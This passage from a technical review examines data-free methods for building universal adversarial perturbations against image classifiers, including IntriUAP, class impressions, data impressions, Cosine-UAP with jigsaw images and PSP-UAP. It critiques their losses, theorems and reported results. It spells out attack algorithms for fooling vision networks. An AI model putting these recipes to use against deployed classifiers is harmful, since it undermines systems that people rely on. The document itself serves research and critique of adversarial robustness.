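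In 2017, Khrulkov and Oseledets applied this idea to several consecutive layers of a network at once. Near a photograph, a layer's matrix of derivatives approximates how δ changes the layer's output. They stacked these matrices for 64 photographs and found the single δ that the combined matrix amplifies most.

Khrulkov and Oseledets use a generalised singular vector, which maximises the size of the output under the attacker's bound on each pixel. An ordinary singular vector maximises it under a bound on the total length of δ, so it can miss a better perturbation. For example, take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let each entry of the input be at most 1 in absolute value. The top singular vector (1, 0) gives an output of length 3, but (1, 1) is also allowed and gives √10, about 3.16.

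For one early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, but the power method avoids storing it. The method starts with an arbitrary vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transpose, rescales the result and repeats, so that the vector gradually approaches the direction the matrix amplifies most. Software for training networks can compute these products without constructing the matrix. With 32 images and 30 rounds, a run took about a minute on one graphics card.

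The best layers gave fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. Layers near the input generally worked better than late ones, and many of the resulting patterns look like dense edges. Using more images hardly helped, which suggests that many photographs are vulnerable in much the same directions. If so, an attacker might be able to find those directions without any photographs.

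### Aligning the disturbance with every layer

IntriUAP, by Yan and Tian, needs no photographs because it uses each layer's weight matrix, which is the same for every photograph. The derivatives that Khrulkov and Oseledets used depend on the photograph, because it determines which ReLUs are on. A convolution can be written as a large matrix, and so can batch normalisation, which after training only rescales and shifts each channel.

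The method first computes vₖ, the right singular vector with the largest singular value, for every linear layer k. It then takes a noise background, adds δ, and follows the disturbance through the network. Writing δₖ for the disturbance that reaches layer k, it adjusts δ to

maximise Σₖ |⟨δₖ, vₖ⟩|,

with every entry of δ between −10 and 10. The brackets stand for the inner product, which equals the length of δₖ times the cosine of its angle to vₖ, since vₖ has length 1.

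Yan and Tian describe the objective as aligning each δₖ with vₖ, but it also rises when δₖ gets longer. A disturbance of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 contributes 9, while one of length 100 with a cosine of 0.1 contributes 10. The sum has no logarithm to even out the layers, so a layer with large disturbances can dominate it.

The role of the background is also unclear. The algorithm computes δₖ₊₁ as Wₖ(xₖ + δₖ) − Wₖxₖ, where Wₖ is the weight matrix and xₖ is the background's input to the layer. The background cancels out, so it should make no difference. Yet the rate on VGG-16 was 93.40% with the range prior, 86.03% with Gaussian noise and 80.40% with uniform noise. Either the actual computation passes the disturbance through the ReLUs, where the background does matter, or the noise also sets the starting value of δ, as another passage of the paper suggests.

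The table compares white-box results from the PyTorch implementations.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, rerun by Liu, Feng and colleagues | 85.24% | 90.01% | 87.34% | 45.87% | 45.96% |
| TRM-UAP | 93.53% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 85.32% | 67.46% |
| IntriUAP | 94.03% | 93.40% | 92.28% | 60.42% | 65.47% |

Yan and Tian call their results the state of the art among data-free methods, but their comparison omits TRM-UAP, which does about as well on four of these networks and far better on GoogLeNet. They also compare IntriUAP with GD-UAP's original 63.08% on VGG-16, which gives a lead of 30.32 points, but the lead over the rerun is 3.39 points. Their table of attacks with few images mistakenly lists Khrulkov and Oseledets's three rates under AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, when they belong to VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. With the rates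 matched correctly, IntriUAP still leads by more than 30 points on both VGG networks.

The objective needs no class scores, so an attacker can use it with only the early part of a network. Yan and Tian tested this on four networks.

| Share of the network available | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 81.35% | 57.95% | 73.51% | 40.65% |
| First 50% | 90.01% | 67.10% | 78.62% | 56.20% |
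| First 75% | 92.77% | 91.49% | 91.31% | 59.81% |
| All | 94.03% | 93.40% | 92.28% | 60.43% |

The paper's abstract reports a 4% loss with only half the linear layers. That is right for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the loss was 26.30 points on VGG-16 and 13.66 on VGG-19. Adding the last quarter of the layers gains less than two points on any VGG network and even less on GoogLeNet, which is consistent with TRM-UAP's finding that an attacker can leave out late layers. On VGG-16, TRM-UAP's best setting kept the first 80% of layers, and IntriUAP's largest gain comes between 50% and 75%.

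### What the theorems establish

Yan and Tian support the method with two theorems about amplification, which they measure with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so it never enlarges a disturbance. The first theorem is that a network's constant is at most the product of its linear layers' largest singular values if all its non-linear layers have a constant of 1. The second, a standard fact of linear algebra, is that the top right singular vector is the input direction a matrix amplifies most.

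From these results Yan and Tian conclude that the linear layers largely determine a network's vulnerability. But the product is only an upper limit, and actual amplification can be much smaller. Suppose the matrix A from the earlier example feeds a second layer B with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). B also has a largest singular value of 3, so the limit for the pair is 3 × 3 = 9. However, B amplifies (1, −1) most, while the direction A amplifies most, (1, 1), becomes (3, 3), which B does not amplify at all. Multiplying the matrices shows that the pair stretches every input by exactly 3, so no input can get the maximum amplification from both layers.

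Real networks are subject to the same limit. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) explains that the bound is tight only if the derivatives of successive layers line up. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) estimated the possible effect of misalignment by assuming that each layer has one dominant direction and that these directions are random and independent. Even with the most favourable pattern of ReLUs, each activation layer then cuts the bound by a factor of about π. By this rule, the bound would be about 100 times too high for a network with five linear layers and about 29 million times too high for VGG-16, which has 16.

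Trained layers are not independent, as Virmaux and Scaman point out and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) repeats, so the real gap may be much smaller. This is hard to check because, according to *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

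IntriUAP can work even if the bound is very loose. Its search follows the disturbance from layer to layer and finds a compromise between the directions. The theorems describe only what would happen if no compromise were needed, so they don't predict how good the compromise will be.

The singular values also don't measure whether the label changes. If a disturbance multiplies every class score by ten, the label stays the same. Khrulkov and Oseledets measured both amplification and fooling, and found only a loose connection. On VGG-16, the perturbation from one layer had a singular value of 1,166 and fooled the network on 52% of images, while the perturbation from another layer had a value of 6,283 and fooled it on 50%. On VGG-19, a perturbation with a value of 785 fooled the network on 60% of images, and one with a value of 1,275 fooled it on 33%. These comparisons are rough because layers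 differ in how large their outputs normally are. A fairer measure would divide by that size.

The theorems also assume that a network is a plain chain of layers, which fits AlexNet and VGG-16 but not ResNet-152 or GoogLeNet. Yan and Tian maintain that the latter two also satisfy the assumptions. For residual blocks, the product formula can be wrong. If all the weights in a block's branch were zero, the formula would give a limit of zero, meaning that the block's output never changes, but the shortcut would still pass the input through intact, with a factor of 1. The correct limit for a block is 1 plus the limit for its branch. For 50 blocks whose branches each have a limit of 1, the original formula gives 1 and the corrected one gives 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, which is too high to be informative.

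A formula for a chain also leaves out the parallel branches of GoogLeNet's inception blocks. Four branches that each preserve the length of a disturbance can together double it. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, causes a smaller problem. Its constant in the L2 norm is 1 only if the windows do not overlap. In AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, though not in VGG-16, the windows overlap, so one changed value can alter several outputs.

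IntriUAP's fooling rates are lowest on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, as expected if the theory explains its success, but this is weak evidence because GD-UAP, which doesn't use singular vectors, shows the same pattern in the rerun. A more direct test would replace each vₖ with a random direction, or with the singular vector that the layer amplifies second most, and run the same search. If the fooling rate on VGG-16 stayed near 93%, the method's success would come from enlarging the disturbance in general, and the particular directions would matter little.

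## Images synthesised from the model: class impressions

GD-UAP, TRM-UAP and IntriUAP disturb a network's inner layers, which changes its labels only indirectly. An attacker who has images can target the labels directly by lowering the network's confidence in the label it gives each image. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri and colleagues do this without photographs. They synthesise 10,000 class impressions from the source model and use them to train a second network, the generator, which outputs perturbations.

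### From noise to a class impression

Stage one makes the images one at a time:

1. Choose a class c, such as "squirrel monkey", and fill an image with random values between 0 and 255.
2. Draw a stopping confidence at random between 0.55 and 0.99.
3. Rotate, rescale and crop the image slightly, add some noise, and feed it to the network.
4. Adjust the pixels to raise the logit of class c.
5. Return to step 3 until the network's probability for c reaches the stopping confidence.

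The probability determines when the search stops, but the search itself raises the logit. A network turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

so p_c can rise either because z_c rises or because the other logits fall. Suppose a network with three classes gives logits of 2, 1 and 1, which makes the first class 57.6% probable. Raising its logit to 5 lifts the probability to 96.5%. Lowering the other two logits to −2 gives exactly the same 96.5%, although the image has no more of the first class in it than before. Mopuri and colleagues found, as earlier work on visualising networks had, that a search on the probability often takes this second route and produces poor images.

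Step 3 makes small changes: a rotation of up to 5 degrees, a scaling factor between 0.95 and 1.025, a random crop, a colour shift, and noise of up to 10 grey levels. A photograph of a monkey keeps its label under changes of this size, and an impression should too. Without these changes, the search could reach a high logit with a fragile pattern that works only at exact pixel positions. The maximum noise also equals the bound on δ. An impression that keeps its label under this noise should not lose it to an arbitrary faint pattern, so the generator has to produce one with the right structure.

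Mopuri and colleagues varied the stopping confidence to reproduce the mix of easy and difficult examples found in photographs, where a network is nearly certain about some pictures and doubtful about others. Even the lowest value, 0.55, guarantees that c is the top label, since the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.45.

Different starting noise leads to different images of the same class. The full set has ten impressions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which takes 10,000 separate searches, and each new source model requires a new set. Zhang and colleagues call the approach complex and resource-intensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that the computation it requires grows with the number of classes.

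### Training the generator

The generator turns ten random numbers between −1 and 1 into a perturbation. Its last step maps every value into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies it by 10, so the output always stays within the bound and needs no clipping. During training, only the generator's weights change.

For a class impression x, let c be the label that the source model gives to x before the attack. The fooling loss is

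L_fool = −log(1 − p_c(x + δ)),

where p_c(x + δ) is the network's remaining confidence in c once δ is added.

| Confidence in the clean label | Fooling loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |

A fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the loss by 2.30, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 lowers it by only 0.59. The generator can therefore reduce the loss most on images that the network still classifies as c with high confidence. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of c is p_c, which is close to 1 at the start and shrinks once the attack has worked. If the loss were p_c itself, the derivative would be p_c(1 − p_c), or about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99, and training would make very little progress at first. The attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero, because the label changes as soon as another class has a higher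 probability than c.

With this loss alone, the generator could ignore its random input and always return the same strong pattern. The diversity loss discourages that. For each class impression in a training batch, the method takes two generated perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂, and compares the network's class probabilities:

L_div = −Σ_x d( p(x + δ₁), p(x + δ₂) ).

Here d is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities. If both perturbations turn an image into "brain coral" with full confidence, the distance is 0. If one turns it into "brain coral" and the other into "puck", again with full confidence, the distance is 1. The image is the same in both cases, so the generator can increase the distance only by making the perturbations differ. The total loss adds the two parts with equal weight.

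To test whether the outputs differed, Mopuri and colleagues added ten generated perturbations to the 50,000 validation images and counted the labels that VGG-F predicted. On average, 95% of the predictions fell on 212 of the 1,000 labels, compared with 173 for the first method. They credit the diversity loss for the wider spread, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Averaging over ten different patterns would widen the spread by itself, and they don't specify how many perturbations the figure of 173 is based on.

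A second check gives stronger support. As the input to the generator for ResNet-152 moved in small steps from one random input to another, the pattern changed smoothly and the fooling rate stayed about the same, so the generator had learned a continuous range of working perturbations.

A defender might train a network on many of these perturbations, though an attacker needs only one. Mopuri and colleagues retrained a network (GoogLeNet, judging by its starting fooling rate) on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images. After two passes through the data, the fooling rate dropped from 75.28% to 62.51%. A new generator trained against the retrained network raised it to 68.72%, and further rounds did not make the network much more robust.

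### White-box results

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | Class impressions | First method, with training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.59% | 92.37% | 93.8% |
| CaffeNet | 80.92% | 89.04% | 93.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44% | 75.28% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 47.10% | 71.59% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 43.62% | 69.45% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78% | 60.72% | 84.0% |
| Mean | 56.58% | 76.41% | 84.67% |

On average, class impressions score 19.83 points higher than Fast Feature Fool and 8.26 points lower than the first method. Nearly half of the gap to the first method comes from ResNet-152.

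Several entries look like mistakes. The 69.45% for VGG-19 is probably a copying error, because another table in the same paper gives 72.84% and lists 69.45% as the rate at which the VGG-19 perturbation fools VGG-16. Liu et al. and Lee et al. both use 72.84%, which would raise the mean to 76.97%. The other table also gives slightly different rates for the first method, with a mean of 84.33%. The 29.78% for Fast Feature Fool on ResNet-152 is identical to GD-UAP's rate on that network with no prior. These discrepancies don't affect the order of the three methods.

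The comparison with Fast Feature Fool can't show how much the images contribute, because the two methods also use different losses. GD-UAP with the range prior, which is missing from the table, averages a 69.22% fooling rate on the same six networks using only noise. Class impressions beat it by less than one percentage point on VGG-F but by 23.42 points on ResNet-152, where GD-UAP's rate was lowest.

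NAG, an earlier generator, is a better yardstick because it uses the same fooling and diversity losses but trains on real images, as Chaubey and colleagues describe in their survey. Zhang and colleagues list its white-box rates on four of the networks:

| Network | NAG, real images | Class impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 90.37% | 75.28% | 15.09 |
| VGG-16 | 77.57% | 71.59% | 5.98 |
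| VGG-19 | 83.78% | 72.84% | 10.94 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.24% | 60.72% | 26.52 |

The average difference is 14.63 points, well above the 8.26-point difference between class impressions and the first method. The first method uses its photographs less effectively, so comparing against it understates the benefit of real images. The generators and training settings may also differ, but the size of the gap on ResNet-152 suggests that class impressions from a deep residual network are poor substitutes for photographs.

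### Targets between the classes

A class impression is synthesised for one class, without regard to the other 999. A network's response to a real photograph is more mixed. For a picture of a cat, it usually assigns some probability to "dog" and almost none to "aeroplane". In *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021) synthesise images that reproduce such mixtures, and call the images data impressions.

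They read the similarities between classes off the last layer. This layer holds one list of weights for each class, which works as a template: the more closely the incoming features line up with it, the higher the logit of that class. The similarity of classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their templates,

C(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖),

and each row of C is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

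The next step is to draw target probabilities for each class from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose a network sorts images into three classes, and the row for "cat" is 1 for cat, 0.6 for dog and almost 0 for aeroplane. The targets average 62.5% cat, 37.5% dog and almost no aeroplane, but a scaling factor β controls how much individual draws vary around these values. With a small β, each draw gives nearly all the probability to a single class, and with a large β, the draws stay close to the average. Nayak and colleagues made half of their images with β = 0.1 and half with β = 1.

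For each target, a search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the network's probabilities match the target. The search divides the network's logits by a temperature of 20 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities much more even. In the earlier example with three classes, a logit lead of 4 gave the top class a probability of 96.5%, but at this temperature the same probability requires a lead of 80. A target with one dominant class therefore requires a far stronger response from the network than a class impression does.

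The similarities appear meaningful. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nayak and colleagues computed a second matrix from the features of real test images. Its correlation with the matrix from the weights was 0.95 by value and 0.62 by rank. The 0.95 is inflated because the diagonal of both matrices holds each class's similarity to itself, which is always the highest value.

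To compare the two kinds of image, Nayak and colleagues used a smaller version of the generator with the same two types of loss.

| Dataset and network | Class impressions | Data impressions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet | 91.10% | 96.45% | 5.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), LeNet | 91.29% | 96.37% | 5.08 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 90.18% | 94.23% | 4.05 |

The gains are consistent, and on MNIST the share of images that keep their label falls from 8.90% to 3.55%. But all three tasks have ten classes and small images, and class impressions already worked well on them. Class impressions did worst on ResNet-152 with 1,000 classes, so a test on that network would be more informative.

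Nayak and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater variety. This is plausible, but a result from Zhang and colleagues counts somewhat against it. A perturbation they computed for VGG-16 from real photographs of a single class did only marginally worse than one computed from all classes. Class variety evidently matters little when the images are real, perhaps because photographs of one class already differ in background, lighting and texture. The temperature is another possible cause of the improvement, since it makes the data impressions stronger as well as more varied.

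According to an appendix to the paper, class impressions are a special case of data impressions with a very small β. This assumes that maximising a logit is equivalent to maximising the corresponding probability, which is true only if the other logits stay fixed. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* uses the logit because the other logits don't stay fixed. A very small β also doesn't reliably produce the intended class. In the example, it would give an almost pure "cat" target in 62.5% of draws and an almost pure "dog" target in the other 37.5%.

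### Whether the images fit the source model too closely

Lee and colleagues object that images optimised against a source model's outputs overfit to that model, so perturbations made from them transfer poorly. Optimising an image to raise a logit exploits any feature that raises it, including quirks that no other network shares. If a class impression's label depends on such quirks, a perturbation can change the label by disrupting them, but it will then have little effect on photographs or other networks.

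The white-box comparison with NAG fits this account, because the generator trained on class impressions fooled the source model on fewer photographs than the one trained on real images. The comparison doesn't prove the account, since the impressions could also be worse training data because they lack things that photographs contain.

Lee and colleagues object that class impressions and AT-UAP-U, which applies image-specific attacks to random noise, overfit to the source model. The evidence on transfer either contradicts this objection or is missing. Of these two methods, Lee and colleagues tested only AT-UAP-U on other networks, where it did better than TRM-UAP for two source models and worse for three others. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues, perturbations from class impressions fooled other networks on 56.12% of images on average, compared with 52.33% for the first method, which used real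 photographs. If the perturbations from class impressions were overfitted to the source, they should have done worse than those from photographs. Mopuri and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which is to synthesise each impression from three networks at once.

Nayak and colleagues provide further evidence that synthesised images contain more than the quirks of the network they came from. They used data impressions to train a new network, the student, to copy the original's outputs, and then tested the student on real images. On MNIST, the student reached 98.77% accuracy, against 99.25% for one trained on the real digits. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 69.56% and 80.08%. The student can also have a different design from the original. A ResNet-18 trained on a VGG-19's impressions reached 74.76%, against 86.58% with real images. The ResNet-18 would have learned little about real photographs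 if the impressions had contained only VGG-19's quirks. Class impressions worked less well than data impressions for training, so some of the objection may still apply to them.

Lee and colleagues' method, PSP-UAP, also gets its images from the source model, but without choosing a class. Its samples are enlarged crops of the unfinished δ plus random noise, and their content varies, at least for the network. DenseNet-121 labelled one whole perturbation "safe" but labelled crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Randomly rotating, rescaling and shuffling the inputs lowered the average fooling rate when the inputs were plain noise but raised it when they were crops, which suggests that the crops have useful structure that noise lacks.

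PSP-UAP averages 89.95% in white-box tests on five networks, compared with 73.89% for class impressions, although the two sets of results come from different software and loss functions. Its success shows that images derived from the source model need not harm an attack. If overfitting does limit class impressions, it is more likely to come from optimising for a single output than from using the source model's weights.

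PSP-UAP is supposed to give extra weight to crops when δ has barely changed their class probabilities, but the printed loss puts the weight w inside a logarithm. Since log(w × a) = log w + log a, a fixed w doesn't affect the direction of the search. Lee and colleagues measured a benefit from the weighting, so their code presumably applies it differently.

### Why an impression is not a recovered photograph

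Stage one does not retrieve pictures from the training set, although the names "class impression" and "model's memory" can suggest that it does. Mopuri and colleagues state that they are not trying to make natural-looking images. The search aims only for a high logit, which a vast number of images can produce, and the one it finds depends on the starting noise. The resulting images show fragments typical of the class, repeated in several places and at several angles, where a photograph would show one animal in one position.

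Data impressions don't resemble the training data any more closely. Nayak and colleagues aim to restore the training data "in a learning sense", meaning that the images should be useful for training other models. They say the images are "visually far away from the training data" and compare them to adversarial examples with no limit on the size of the perturbation. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles the training data. An impression shows what the network responds to for a class as a whole, not whether an attacker can extract individual training pictures from the weights.

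Other synthesis methods aim for realistic images. Nayak and colleagues discuss several that favour smooth images and match the averages and variances that a network's batch-normalisation layers store from the training data. These methods use more of the information in the weights file, but they work only on networks with such layers.

### Images from generative models

An attacker can also get realistic images from a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into pictures. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attacker who buys or requests such images through a public interface, trains a substitute for the target network on them, and uses the substitute to create transfer attacks. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights but has to query the target for labels.

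The generator's losses would work equally well with images from a diffusion model, because they require only the source model's own label for each image. But a diffusion model has learned from a large set of real photographs, collected by someone other than the attacker, so its output is closer to a proxy dataset than to a class impression.

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) targets diffusion models, computing a single perturbation that protects pictures from being edited by them. Its data-free version follows TRM-UAP and trains on jigsaw patterns, which take almost no computation to produce, rather than on images synthesised from the model.

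## Artificial images in place of real ones

To make class impressions, an attacker has to run thousands of separate searches for each source model. But a program can draw simple artificial images almost instantly, and the same images work for any source model. Zhang and colleagues tested such images in 2021 with their Cosine-UAP method. They also ran it with the same loss on noise and on real photographs, so their results show how much the choice of input matters.

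### Comparing the logits before and after

Write z(x) for the list of logits that the source model gives to an image x. Cosine-UAP looks for the δ that minimises the cosine of the angle between the logits with and without δ:

Loss = z(x)·z(x + δ) / ( ‖z(x)‖ ‖z(x + δ)‖ ).

The loss is 1 when the two lists of logits point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (6, 2, 3), and therefore the first label. Adding δ could have any of these effects:

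| Logits with δ added | Cosine | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 4, 6) | 1.00 | First class, as before |
| (2, 6, 3) | 0.67 | Second class |
| (1, −3, −2) | −0.23 | First class, as before |
| (−6, −2, −3) | −1.00 | Second class |

Doubling all the logits makes the network more confident but doesn't change the cosine, so it doesn't help the search. Swapping the first two logits changes the label and lowers the cosine to 0.67.

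The third row shows a weakness of the loss. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the cosine still falls to −0.23. A low cosine therefore doesn't guarantee a new label, though this seems to cause little trouble in practice. With ImageNet photographs as input, Cosine-UAP changed more than 90% of labels on each of the five networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

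Many other methods use the cross-entropy loss, which measures the network's confidence in the correct class, so each training image needs a correct label. Cosine-UAP only compares the network's outputs for the same image with and without the perturbation. Working without labels is essential for artificial images, since a patchwork of colours has no correct class.

The generator trained on class impressions also does not need correct labels, because it attacks whichever label the network gives. But a network may give its top labels nearly equal scores on an artificial image, and then a tiny change can replace the top label. The cosine depends on all 1,000 logits, so the search can continue after the top label has changed.

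The search starts with δ at zero. Each step averages the gradient of the loss over a batch of images, updates δ and clips it to the bound. A run of 1,000 steps takes about a minute on one graphics card.

### What a jigsaw image imitates

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, because most of them belong to the same patch of sky, wall or fur. The patches vary in size, so a photograph contains both coarse and fine detail. Random noise lacks the similarity between neighbouring pixels, because each pixel's value is independent of its neighbours' values.

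Zhang and colleagues designed their jigsaw images to have both properties. A jigsaw image is a patchwork that is smooth within each piece and has edges between the pieces. Smaller pieces give the image a higher frequency, meaning that the pixel values change more quickly across it. The program varies the frequency at random from image to image.

The table shows white-box fooling rates for Cosine-UAP with different inputs, at the usual bound of 10.

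| Input | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 82.6% | 40.3% | 72.3% | 64.4% | 47.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.5% | 48.7% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| Flat images | 80.0% | 39.9% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 29.9% |
| Jigsaws, one frequency | 89.1% | 78.6% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 62.9% |
| Jigsaws, varied frequency | 91.07% | 87.57% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 65.35% |
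| ImageNet training images | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

Replacing Gaussian noise with jigsaws closes 93% of the gap to real images on GoogLeNet but only 38% on ResNet-152. Deep residual networks were also the hardest to fool with GD-UAP and class impressions, although those methods use quite different losses.

Smoothness alone isn't enough. Flat images, which have no edges, beat Gaussian noise on the two VGG networks but did 20 points worse on ResNet-152. Jigsaws of a single frequency beat flat images by 38.7 points on GoogLeNet and 33.0 on ResNet-152. Varying the frequency added another 9 points on GoogLeNet and 2 to 6 on the other networks.

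These results fit the idea that jigsaws work because they resemble photographs, but don't establish it. Jigsaws differ from noise in several ways, including their long straight edges, which are rare in many photographs. A useful control would be noise filtered to have the same mix of frequencies as photographs.

The improvement seems to come from the images more than from the loss. With Gaussian noise, Cosine-UAP averages 67.9% over the five networks, slightly less than the 70.88% that GD-UAP reached with its activation loss in the later rerun. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different settings.

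Zhang and colleagues point out that jigsaws do about as well as the first method did with real training images, averaging 84.1% against 82.5%. But jigsaws do much worse on ResNet-152, where the first method reached 84.0%. The first method also uses photographs less effectively than Cosine-UAP, which averages 94.2% with ImageNet images. Replacing photographs with jigsaws therefore lowers the average by about 10 points.

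A few photographs are enough to recover much of that loss. Zhang and colleagues ran Cosine-UAP on 32 photographs, which they rotated, cropped and flipped at random. The resulting perturbations fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 93.5% of images each, more than those made with an unlimited supply of jigsaws. The cropping often removed the main object, which would be a problem for a loss function that relies on correct labels. Since 32 photographs can't cover 1,000 classes, jigsaws probably lack something more basic than information about the classes, such as natural texture.

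The finished perturbation is also sensitive to image size. The jigsaw perturbation for VGG-16, computed for images of 224 by 224 pixels, fooled the network on 89.48% of images at that size. At four other sizes from 112 to 336 pixels, the rate was between 54% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues then resized the perturbation at random during training, which lowered the fooling rate by 3.32 percentage points at the original size and raised it by between 3.48 and 10.21 points at the others.

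### Noise pushed towards a random label

Random noise becomes much more useful if the attacker first adapts it to the source model. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) does this in the data-free version of its method, AT-UAP. Each training image starts as plain grey with faint noise. Ten small steps then change the pixels to make the source model assign the image a randomly chosen label, and the search adjusts δ to lower that label's logit. The pixel changes grow stronger during the run, making the images increasingly resistant to δ.

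On VGG-16, the method reached a fooling rate of 94.50%. When Li and colleagues replaced the adapted images with plain grey ones, the rate fell to 51.14%, and with Gaussian noise of matching strength it fell to 30.56%. Noise did worse than plain grey on all five networks. It also did far worse than in the tests of Cosine-UAP, where Gaussian noise gave 76.1% on VGG-16. A result for "random noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the strength of the noise and the loss.

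The adapted images look meaningless to a person, but the source model's weights determine the changes, so the images are not purely artificial. They are more like class impressions than jigsaws. Ten steps take much less computation than a full search for a class impression, though, and the method makes new images throughout the run instead of preparing a set in advance.

### Crops of the perturbation itself

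A universal perturbation tends to push most images towards the same label. When the Cosine-UAP perturbation computed from ImageNet images was added to the validation images, VGG-16 labelled 90.1% of them "brain coral". Zhang and colleagues also found that the average logits of the perturbed images closely matched the logits for the perturbation alone. The network thus responds to the faint pattern much as it would to a picture with strong content of its own.

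Lee and colleagues concluded that the unfinished perturbation could itself serve as a source of training images. Each step of their method, PSP-UAP, works as follows:

1. Add the current δ to random noise to make one picture.
2. Cut ten random regions out of the picture and enlarge each to full size. These crops take the place of photographs.
3. Choose a transformation at random: a rotation of up to 6 degrees, a change of scale by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of the four quarters of the image.
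4. Apply the transformation to each crop, with and without δ added, and compare the network's class probabilities in the two cases.
5. Give each crop a weight, which is larger if δ changed its probabilities less.
6. Adjust δ to raise the activations for the crops with δ added, then clip it to the bound.

The noise becomes more complex during the run, as in the TRM-UAP method of Liu and colleagues. The loss comes from GD-UAP, with the weight added:

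Loss = −Σ_n Σᵢ log( wₙ × ‖aᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂ ).

Here xₙ is a crop, T is the transformation, and aᵢ is the activation at layer i. The weight wₙ is 1 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists of probabilities. The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. Two crops with divergences of 0.5 and 4 have weights of 2 and 0.25, so the more resistant crop counts eight times as much.

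There is some reason to concentrate on resistant images. Zhang and colleagues compared two perturbations from separate runs on VGG-16. One left the labels of 1,282 validation images unchanged and the other 1,307, with 1,028 images in both groups. Only about 34 would be in both by chance. The resistant photographs tended to contain many edges or repetitive patterns. Giving resistant images extra weight might therefore help where ordinary training keeps failing, although crops of a perturbation may resist for different reasons than photographs do.

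However, the loss as printed can't produce this emphasis, because a constant weight inside the logarithm has no effect on the search. If the weight instead varies with δ during the gradient calculation, it is counterproductive. Since w is 1 divided by the divergence, −log w is the logarithm of the divergence, so lowering the loss would push δ towards changing the probabilities less.

Placing the weight outside the logarithm, as w × log a, would give resistant crops a larger gradient, as Lee and colleagues describe. The printed algorithm also adds the gradient of the loss to δ instead of subtracting it, which would weaken the activations. The weight's placement and the sign are probably both errors in the write-up, because the experiments produced strong perturbations.

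### Which parts of PSP-UAP help

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of the method by computing perturbations on ResNet-152 and measuring fooling rates on that network and four others. Crops worked better than the same number of noise images. Adding either the weights or the transformations to the crops improved the results further, and adding both worked best overall.

Lee and colleagues report in their supplement that the pattern was less regular with other source models. Replacing noise with crops made less difference on AlexNet. For perturbations computed on VGG-19 and Inception-v3, adding the weights alone lowered the fooling rate on several target models. The full method still had the highest average fooling rate on networks other than the source.

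The transformations help with crops but hurt with plain noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the "semantic" content of the crops, that is, patterns the network associates with different classes. Rotating or enlarging such a pattern gives the search a new example, as it would with a photograph.

Another part of the explanation may be that the method transforms the crop after adding δ, so it distorts δ too. The search then has to find a δ that works when rotated, enlarged or cut into quarters, although the actual attack always applies δ unchanged. With crops, the extra variety may outweigh this handicap. Rotating noise only produces more noise, so the search gains little to offset it. This would also fit a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge: the transformations sometimes reduce the white-box fooling rate even with crops. They attribute the reduction to the activation loss,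 because transformations affect features in early layers more than in later ones.

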